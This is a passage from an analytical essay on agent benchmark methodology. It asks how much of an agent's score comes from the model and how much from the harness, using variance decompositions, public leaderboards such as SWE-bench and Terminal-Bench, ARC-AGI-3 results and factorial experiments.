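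The ranking also reverses, since B wins by 10 points under harness 1 and A wins by 8 under harness 2. Averaged over both harnesses, A trails by 1 point, but the interaction shifts the gap by 9 points in B's favour under harness 1 and by 9 in A's favour under harness 2. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction component is larger than the model component. The harness component doesn't affect the ranking because it raises or lowers both models' scores equally.

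Scores like these could arise if B already checks its own work and harness 2 adds a check that mostly helps A. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect a harness with more verification to help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation, which is that models differ in "harness-use capability", their skill at working with a particular interface or form of feedback. A harness that requires too much of this skill can hide what a model is otherwise able to do.

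The thesis uses the variance across harnesses for each model (HV) and the variance across models under each harness (MV). Model A's scores of 50 and 70 have a variance of 100, and model B's scores of 60 and 62 have a variance of 1, so average HV is 50.5. This equals the harness component plus the interaction, 30.25 + 20.25. The variance across models is 25 under harness 1 and 16 under harness 2, so average MV is 20.5. This equals the model component plus the same interaction, 0.25 + 20.25. The two averages add up to 71, which is more than the total variance, because both include the interaction.

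*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that if every model runs equally often under every harness, average HV is larger than average MV exactly when the harness component is larger than the model component. The interaction cancels out of the comparison.

A large HV is not evidence that performance depends on the pairing of model and harness, or that different models need different harnesses. The thesis could pass its own test without any interaction between the two if a better harness raised every model's score by the same amount and left their ranking unchanged.

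Zhang and colleagues also state a second version of the thesis, that the harness and interaction components together exceed the model component. The two versions can give different results. Suppose model A scores 58 and 70 under two harnesses, while model B scores 56 under both. The components are then 16 for the model, 9 for the harness and 9 for the interaction. The second version holds, because the harness and interaction components add up to 18. But average MV is 25 and average HV is 18, so the same scores count as a refutation under the official test.

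### Does recovery belong to the harness?

The weakest part of the control account is its claim that recovery depends on the harness alone. The definition of stability counts against this claim because it uses the expected distance from the goal at the next step. That distance is an average over the actions the model might take, so swapping the model changes it even when the harness stays the same.

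Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined records of agents using browsers and desktop applications and found that the agents fixed 54.8% of 1,202 errors without outside help. The rate was 45.6% for agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for those built on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap was still about 20 points on tasks where all the models made errors. This suggests that upgrading the model affects recovery. However, the comparison does not isolate the model's effect, because Duan and colleagues count an agent's built-in retries as self-recovery, and the models may have made errors of different difficulty.

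Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a more direct test. Letta, a company that builds agents, had a weak model fail at terminal tasks and then had stronger models continue from the state it left behind. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on fresh tasks, at 34.8%, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on fresh tasks. These models are old now, but the result suggests that recovery depends partly on the model's skill. Models also did worst when they received the full history of failed actions, and better with a summary or no history. The harness normally determines which of these a model receives.

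Drift follows a similar pattern. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the model's output instead of its context, as the divergence between a model's predictions and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In conversations of about eight turns, drift levelled off at different levels for different models. Reminding a model of its goal lowered the level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. So a harness can reduce this kind of drift, but the amount of drift it has to reduce depends on the model.

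Zhang and colleagues are right that models need feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of agents on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct their reasoning when they rely only on their own judgement. A tool's error message provides outside information, but it helps only if the harness passes it to the model and the model understands it and responds sensibly.

Developers can also choose whether the harness or the model recovers from errors. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which an agent collects trade records from a faulty data service. In the original harness, ordinary code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models tied exactly, even when the researchers graded the records against the correct answers. When the models had to do those jobs themselves,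 scores across eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. Some of that spread came from weak models struggling to write out the records, but the example still shows a very large interaction, because model differences that had no effect under the first harness determined the scores under the second.

### How the result depends on what researchers compare

All of these variances depend on which models and harnesses are included, so adding a much weaker model can change the result, as with Li and colleagues' thesis. In the worked example, adding a third model that scores 20 under harness 1 and 24 under harness 2 raises the model component from 0.25 to about 330, or from under 1% of the total variance to about 90%.

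The same thing happens with real data. On *MedicalHarness*'s test of finding facts in long patient histories, the ratio of average HV to average MV was 0.64 across five models but 1.45 across three of those five, with the same harnesses and tasks. Zhang and colleagues' 3 × 3 experiment gave a ratio of 7.8, using models they had picked for their similar scores and harnesses they had designed to differ. Estimates of the harness effect also appear fragile in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), where they were among the results that changed most when researchers removed one combination of benchmark and harness at a time.

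Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They have no agreed way to sample harnesses or to measure how much two harnesses differ. They also judge which models are comparable from leaderboard scores, which already depend on harnesses. Until someone fixes in advance how to choose the harnesses and models, a researcher can get a high or a low ratio by choosing what to compare. I therefore put little weight on any single ratio.

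Whether parts interact can also depend on the scale used to measure success. Suppose a better harness raises every model's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1. A model at 50% rises to 73%, while a model at 88% rises only to 95%. The harness and model therefore interact when success is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured in log-odds. But changing the scale cannot create or remove a ranking reversal, which is another reason to look for reversals.

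*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses log-odds to analyse public results from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its main comparison includes only models run under several harnesses and harnesses that ran several models. On SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%. Even the pairing's small share includes random variation between runs and unrecorded differences between versions of a harness. Adding only a model effect and a harness effect in log-odds predicted the scores of untried SWE-bench pairings with an average error of 7.4 points, compared with 13.7 points when adding the effects in percentages.

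This is close to the conflict that Zhang and colleagues said would count against their thesis. They could fairly reply that Bulut's data fall outside its scope because public leaderboards mix strong and weak models. But the control equations do not predict a large interaction within that scope either. The equations hold whether γ is zero, the few percent that Bulut found, or as large as in the trade-records task.

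## What public leaderboards show

Bulut's figures come from public leaderboards, where developers post benchmark scores. These often list the same model in several harnesses, or the same harness with several models, so anyone can compare pairings without paying for runs. But nobody planned these comparisons, and teams choose which model and harness to combine, tune them together and decide what to submit, so a difference between two entries can have several causes.

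### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

In the SWE-bench Verified scores that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) solved 33.6% of the issues with SWE-agent and 53.6% with PatchPilot, a harness with a more structured repair process. Using a better model made a similar difference. A version of SWE-agent with extra tools solved 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

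Part of the 20-point gap between harnesses may come from a model upgrade under an unchanged name. The 33.6% entry is dated 20 June 2024, while the other entries use an October 2024 version of the model wherever Guo and colleagues could identify the version. Without the 33.6% entry, the five remaining harnesses range only from 49.0% to 53.6%.

The gap between two open harnesses was less than one percentage point for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much larger system with file editing and web browsing. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own harness.

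Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 134 submissions to the same leaderboard. Among models submitted with at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. Some of this gap has little to do with the choice of harness, since scores differed by a median of 5.4 points when a team resubmitted the same harness and model later. EPAM, a software company, submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 issues. The top entries are also too close to rank. The first two solved 396 issues each, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed by more than chance could explain.

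These scores are now out of date. By September 2026, three models had passed 96% in mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, take their main leaderboard example from SWE-Bench Pro instead. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. These results support the thesis for models of similar strength, although they compare six models with only two harnesses.

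Their second example is weaker. Adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which they take as a visible interaction between model and harness. But they also report that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, and an equal gain for every model is a harness effect rather than an interaction. Gains that similar can reverse a ranking only if the models were almost tied or if only one of them had the tool.

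### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has stricter rules. Official submissions must make five attempts at each task and may not change the time limits or computing resources. Guo and colleagues found 20 models that appeared in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, and 14 of the models had gaps of at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents.

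Model upgrades also raised scores a great deal. In Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, scores rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

Guo and colleagues also studied how the agents ran. They matched 48 of the 75 public submissions that had logs to entries on the current leaderboard. These are some of the results:

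| Model | Harness | Score | Median agent time | Attempts that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SageAgent | 78.4% | 5.7 min | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Mux | 74.6% | 5.5 min | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminus 2 | 64.7% | 8.9 min | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 6.3 min | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 9.6 min | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mux | 66.5% | 5.9 min | 10.3% |
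| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 5.3 min | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | TongAgents | 80.2% | 11.1 min | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-KIRA | 74.8% | 6.5 min | 9.7% |

Two models were tested in both Mux and Terminus 2, which allows a small factorial comparison. Moving from Terminus 2 to Mux added 9.9 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 3.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The benefit of Mux therefore seems to depend on the model, though GPT-5.3-Codex scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in both harnesses.

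Timeouts may explain part of Mux's advantage, since a harness that finishes more often has more chances to pass. With GPT-5.3-Codex, Mux's timeout rate was 12.6 percentage points lower than Terminus 2's, while it gave the model about four times as much text to read (a median of 239,000 input tokens per attempt, against 58,000). Timeouts cannot fully explain the scores, though, because TongAgents has both the highest score in the table and the highest timeout rate.

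The gaps are even wider on WebArena, a benchmark where agents work on realistic copies of websites. Guo and colleagues found GPT-4o scores ranging from 19.2% to 54.6% across different harnesses. They treat these scores as results for whole systems, because the systems also differed in search budgets, retries and sometimes training data.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many differences between submitters disappear if one group runs all the evaluations. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that the leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses, but that many combinations are still missing.

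The largest gaps are on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a subset of 50 coding tasks. Kapoor and colleagues compared SWE-agent, built for such tasks, with their own general-purpose harness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. For o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the gap was about 48 points.

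A gap of 48 points is 24 tasks out of 50, which is too large to dismiss as noise. The estimate is still imprecise because most entries on the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard are single runs. In one Claude Opus 4.1 entry, two runs of the same agent scored 54% and 68%.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that these gaps are much larger than the spread between models in either harness, which is wrong for the full leaderboard. In SWE-agent alone, scores run from 6% or less for DeepSeek R1 to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning, a spread of at least 66 points. Their claim could hold only for a narrower group of comparable models.

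The lowest scores also look suspicious. The leaderboard lists OpenAI's o3 twice, at 46% and 0%, and the 0% run cost $586. GPT-4.1 appears at 44% and 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 44% in the general harness. A model that can solve nearly half the tasks in one harness and almost none in another has probably hit a specific obstacle, such as a format it cannot write or a command that fails every time. That is a real problem for anyone using the harness, but a small repair might remove most of the gap. The difference in scores is therefore poor evidence of how much good harness design can add.

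The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on the coding subset and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published computational research. This is mainly an average effect of the harness.

The best evidence that the right harness depends on the model comes from Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites. Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The pairing also affected cost. Testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their scores were two points apart.

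### Separating the model's ability from the harness's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to separate the two contributions with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In an exam, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Ge and colleagues treat the agent as the student and split its ability in two:

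$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_h - b_j)$$

θ<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, θ<sub>h</sub> is the harness's contribution, *b*<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of task *j*, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The formula has no term for the pairing of model and harness, so it assumes that a good harness helps every model equally in log-odds.

To test this, Ge and colleagues hid the results of some pairings, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The formula gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92.3% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A version that also used the hidden results did only slightly better, at 94.9% and 93.5%. They conclude that the two abilities add up without interacting.

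The test is weaker than it looks, because most of the predictive power comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone gives 85.2% and 83.9%. Bulut tested the assumption more directly by adding a term for each pairing, which improved the fit on both benchmarks by far more than chance would explain. The effects are therefore not strictly additive, although the pairings accounted for only a small share of the variation.

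Bulut's small harness share (5% to 14% where models and harnesses overlap) is compatible with Guo and colleagues' median gap of 13.6 points. Harnesses make a noticeable difference, but their share is small because differences between the models on the leaderboard have a much larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut's estimates imply that a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% success rate to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%.

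Knowing the harness also did little to improve predictions. For untried pairings of model and harness on SWE-bench, Bulut's predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points, no better than the 7.2 points from using the model's average score in other harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the harness helped slightly, reducing the average error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

These shares are uncertain. Of the 111 models in Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 appear in just one harness, so the overlapping part contains only 35 runs. In those runs, the harness share could plausibly be from 2% to 39%.

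Liu and colleagues found stronger signs of interaction in similar data, where six of their nine tests were significant. In one of their largest reversals, EPAM's agent solved slightly more issues than Agentless, a fixed repair pipeline, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but far fewer with GPT-4o. However, EPAM's result with Claude is the average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Agentless solved 254 with Claude, so if only the weakest EPAM submission were counted, Agentless would lead with both models and the reversal would disappear.

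This reversal, if it is real, is in the ranking of the harnesses, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o in both harnesses. Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two harnesses and found that the ranking of the models reversed in 2 of 15 cases, both with small gaps. On these leaderboards, the best harness seems to depend on the model more often than the best model depends on the harness.

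That may change. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may break down as developers train more models together with specialised harnesses.

### A current case: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

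The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by about three in the adapter. The adapter also cost less at every setting. On games the model solved in both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster. A likely reason is that the model no longer had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

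The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, but it scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2 a Standard score of 79%, while ARC Prize lists it at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter. Fable therefore leads by about 9 points in the Standard harness but trails by about 2 on the highest listed scores. The second comparison is between whole systems, because each model's adapter uses different features.

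An earlier dispute shows how much a score can depend on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran its model with preserved reasoning and compaction and reported 38.3% (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that developers may use general settings open to all customers, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He was willing to accept less equal comparisons between companies as long as they report their settings and costs clearly.

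Such labels are easy to lose. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% as the model's score. News reports then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out about TNW's own coverage. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still an enormous improvement and comes from the model.

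### What else differs between two entries

Reasoning settings are hard to match across models. Kapoor and colleagues used a "high" setting of 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI does not publish what its own "high" means. In the same study, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes Terminal-Bench scores, reports that some harnesses adjust reasoning effort in ways that evaluators cannot control. Its main table also keeps only the best harness for each model, so a model that many teams have tried has more chances to score well.

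Retries and budgets create similar problems. A company's harness may generate several solutions and submit the most promising one. Guo and colleagues reasonably count this as part of the harness, but it means some of the advantage comes from using more computing power. Developers have also scored different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could mean anything from about 72% to 76% on all 500.

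The model served under a given name can change. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version at the same address. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several hosts, could send successive calls to copies of a model that were compressed to different degrees.

Broken software can greatly exaggerate the gap between harnesses. If an agent reaches a provider's usage limit and fails silently, the grader marks the answer wrong. OpenAI removed an option from o3 and o4-mini that many harnesses relied on, and those harnesses broke until someone updated their code. Faulty records have the same effect. Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% whose detailed file marked every task as a failure. Including that file and one other would have made the estimated effect of pairing more than five times as large.

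A harness can also gain unfairly. Kapoor and colleagues dropped one harness for τ-bench after discovering that its built-in examples included actual test tasks.

### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

SWE-bench scores suggest that the gap between harnesses narrows with newer models, since it fell from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. But those two gaps compare different sets of harnesses. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent provide a fairer comparison because both ran Claude Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4.5, and the gap between them fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. The size of that fall depends on the settings. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking but 74.4% with medium reasoning, which would make the gap 3.2 points.

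Terminal-Bench has a similar case. GPT-5 scored 14.4 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, while GPT-5.2 scored 8.9 points higher. The gap also narrows in log-odds, so the 100% limit on scores doesn't fully explain the change. But the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, still differed by 20.8 points between its best and worst harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, the gains from OpenAI's adapted setup showed no clear trend, at 30.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37.2 for GPT-6 Astra at its best settings and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

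Any trend is hard to interpret because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that solves 97% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness can gain at most three points from a better harness, however useful that harness might be on harder tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached 100% with the adapter, so any future improvement in the Standard harness will narrow the gap.

Harnesses have also changed along with the models. Few teams would now submit a new model with a crude harness from 2024, so the weakest pairings tend to be missing from the leaderboards. Newer models have also had less time to appear in unusual harnesses, which makes their range of scores smaller, because adding entries can widen a range but never narrow it. To measure the trend, researchers would need to run several generations of models in the same set of harnesses, on tasks that are still difficult for the newest models.

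## Experiments that vary both the model and the harness

In factorial tests, researchers run every pairing of the chosen models and harnesses, including pairings missing from the leaderboards. Two such tests on coding tasks led to almost opposite conclusions about how much the harness matters.

### Two coding tests with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pairing. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because a coding leaderboard had placed the three within 0.8 points of one another. They wrote the harnesses themselves and made them deliberately unequal:

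- The minimal harness added every step to the context, passed raw error messages to the model and never retried a failed tool call.
- The improved harness summarised older steps, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retried after temporary failures.
- The full harness also checked the model's work at each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state.

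| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The full harness scored 13 points higher than the minimal one with GLM-5.1 and 8.5 points higher with each of the other two models. Changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5 points. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. The ranking of two models reversed between two harnesses in six of the nine possible comparisons (three pairs of models for each of three pairs of harnesses).

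In the logs, models in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke tests that had passed before. Checks in the full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had not run any tests. These differences may explain why the better harnesses helped. A better harness did not always cost more. GPT-5.4's runs cost $34 in the minimal harness and $23 in the full one, where it used about half as many tokens.

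Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three existing harnesses on all 642 tasks of their repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They ran each pairing of model and harness once, with internet access blocked. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
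|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness made little difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but changed the score of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by up to 7.5 points. Dan and colleagues found that the task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a single run passed or failed, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the pairing of model and harness for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation within tasks that none of these factors explained.

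The harness had a larger effect on token use, though only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. Runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of passing, for all three models and with the harness held constant.

### Why the two tests disagree

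Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Zhang and colleagues analysed average scores, while Dan and colleagues analysed whether each run passed or failed. Whether one run passes depends mostly on luck and how hard the task is, and averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the variation from both. The same harness effect therefore accounts for a tiny share of the variance in single outcomes but a large share of the variance in averages.

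The harness's share of the variance depends heavily on whether it is calculated for average scores or single outcomes. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in average scores, but it would account for only about 0.7% of the variance in single outcomes. In Dan and colleagues' grid, the harness accounts for 0.3% of the variance in single outcomes and the model for 2.7%. For average scores, those shares would be about 9% for the harness and 80% for the model. Comparing 88% with 0.3% would therefore make the harness seem to matter hundreds of times more in Zhang and colleagues' test than in Dan and colleagues'.

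The ratio of harness variance to model variance is a fairer comparison because both variances in each ratio are on the same scale. Dan and colleagues' results give a ratio of 0.22, whether it is calculated from the average scores or from the pass/fail shares. Zhang and colleagues' ratio is 7.8, about 35 times larger, so the choice of scale does not explain the whole disagreement.

The choice of models and harnesses explains most of the remaining difference between the two ratios. Zhang and colleagues tested models that were nearly tied, which kept the model variance small, and included a crude, minimal harness, which made the harness variance large. Without that harness, their ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. Dan and colleagues used harnesses that people actually work with and included one model, Inkling, that was well behind the other two. Without Inkling, their ratio rises from 0.22 to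 about 0.8. After both changes, the ratios differ by a factor of about four instead of 35.

Dan and colleagues' scores are also close to the 100% limit, but the limit narrows the gaps between models as well as those between harnesses, so it does not explain their low ratio. On the 51 tasks they label as hard, of which Inkling solved between 21 and 32, the gaps between harnesses are much wider but the ratio is even lower, at 0.13.

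The limit does affect how the interaction between model and harness looks. Moving from OpenCode to Pi lowered Inkling's score by 7.5 points and Kimi K3's by only 1.7, which suggests that Inkling depended far more on the harness. However, the number of failures nearly doubled for both models, from 54 to 102 for Inkling and from 15 to 26 for Kimi K3. By this measure, GLM-5.3 is the exception, with 23 failures in OpenCode and 22 in Pi.

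Zhang and colleagues show that a team with a poor harness and a choice of equally good models should improve the harness. Dan and colleagues show that a team choosing among decent harnesses and unequal models should pick the model first. Neither result shows whether the model or the harness matters more in general.

### How much scores vary by chance

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) measured this variation over 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next token. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their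 tokens, and these small early differences led to different strategies. A reported gain of two or three points from a single pass may therefore be noise.

Those figures are for 500 tasks, and smaller tests are noisier. If the same noise applied to 100 tasks, the standard deviation would be more than 3 points, and two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 4. Zhang and colleagues' nine pairs of runs never differed by more than 1 point. Their models may be more consistent than the ones Bjarnason and colleagues tested, but the agreement is surprisingly close, and it would be risky to assume that noise is normally this low.

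Chance also affects which tasks end up in the test. A score of 58% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so a different sample of similar tasks could easily have given 53% or 63%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model is tested on the same tasks. Even so, if two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

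Zhang and colleagues' test is weak evidence that the models' ranking depends on the harness, because most of the reversals are too small to be reliable. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. In the largest, GLM-5.1 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved harness and led by 5 in the full one. The test is good evidence, however, that a better harness helps. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 10 points on average, and every model improved at both steps in both runs.

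Dan and colleagues tested the differences between harnesses task by task. With Inkling, OpenCode solved 66 tasks that Pi did not, and Pi solved 18 that OpenCode did not, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. Only one of the six comparisons between harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was statistically significant, and one significant result in six is unremarkable.

The τ-bench experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues (the group behind the trade-records task) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the benchmark's four built-in harnesses. Changing the harness changed a model's success rate by up to 26.7 points, and GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness but came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each harness, once per task, so a 26.7-point change is a difference of four tasks.

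The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in outcomes and the model for 0.8%. In a test this small, noise alone could produce up to about 1.7% for the harness and 1.1% for the model. The noise figure is higher for the harness because the test has more harnesses than models. The researchers acknowledge that the noise is about as large as the differences and present the numbers only as estimates.

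### Larger tests with current models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran a larger test with recent models. (They are not the Li and colleagues who wrote *Agent Harness Engineering*.) They tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added six pairings of a model with its developer's own harness, for 66 combinations in all. TUA-Bench covers general work through a command line, ALE-CLI covers professional workflows, and Terminal-Bench 4 has the hardest tasks. These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, out of 63, that the two strongest models solved:

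| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −11 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | −19 |

Between OpenHands and Pi, the gap between the models moved by 24 tasks, or 38 points. Li and colleagues ran each task only once and did not measure the noise, but the standard error of that shift is about 12 points by a cautious estimate. The shift is about three times that size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for its being one of the most extreme in the study. It is less certain that the models' ranking reversed. GPT-6 Astra clearly leads in Pi, but Claude leads in OpenHands by only 8 points, with a standard error of about 9. The results therefore show that Claude lost much more than GPT-6 Astra by moving to Pi, but not that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

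Averaged over the five models, the four harnesses performed similarly, solving between 17.6 and 21.8 of the 63 tasks. By the earlier variance formula, the interaction component was about six times the harness component, although noise could account for up to half of the interaction. In Zhang and colleagues' coding test, by contrast, the harness component was about nine times the interaction. A team choosing a harness for Terminal-Bench 4 would therefore need results for its own model, because a ranking averaged over models would be of little help.

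Li and colleagues read through matched runs to find out why the fit varied. When something went wrong, the model started the repair itself in 180 of 192 cases. The runs differed in whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3 started a command in an image editor that would never finish. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so the run waited until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, Kimi K3 made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi K3 worked out the cause, found that the command had already produced the image, checked it and passed.

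GPT-6 Astra was less exposed to this problem because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi. The harm from a missing time limit therefore depends on the model. Malformed edits led to a similar interaction between model and harness in OpenHands, which ends a run after repeated identical errors. OpenHands ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit without the required text. Kimi K3 avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

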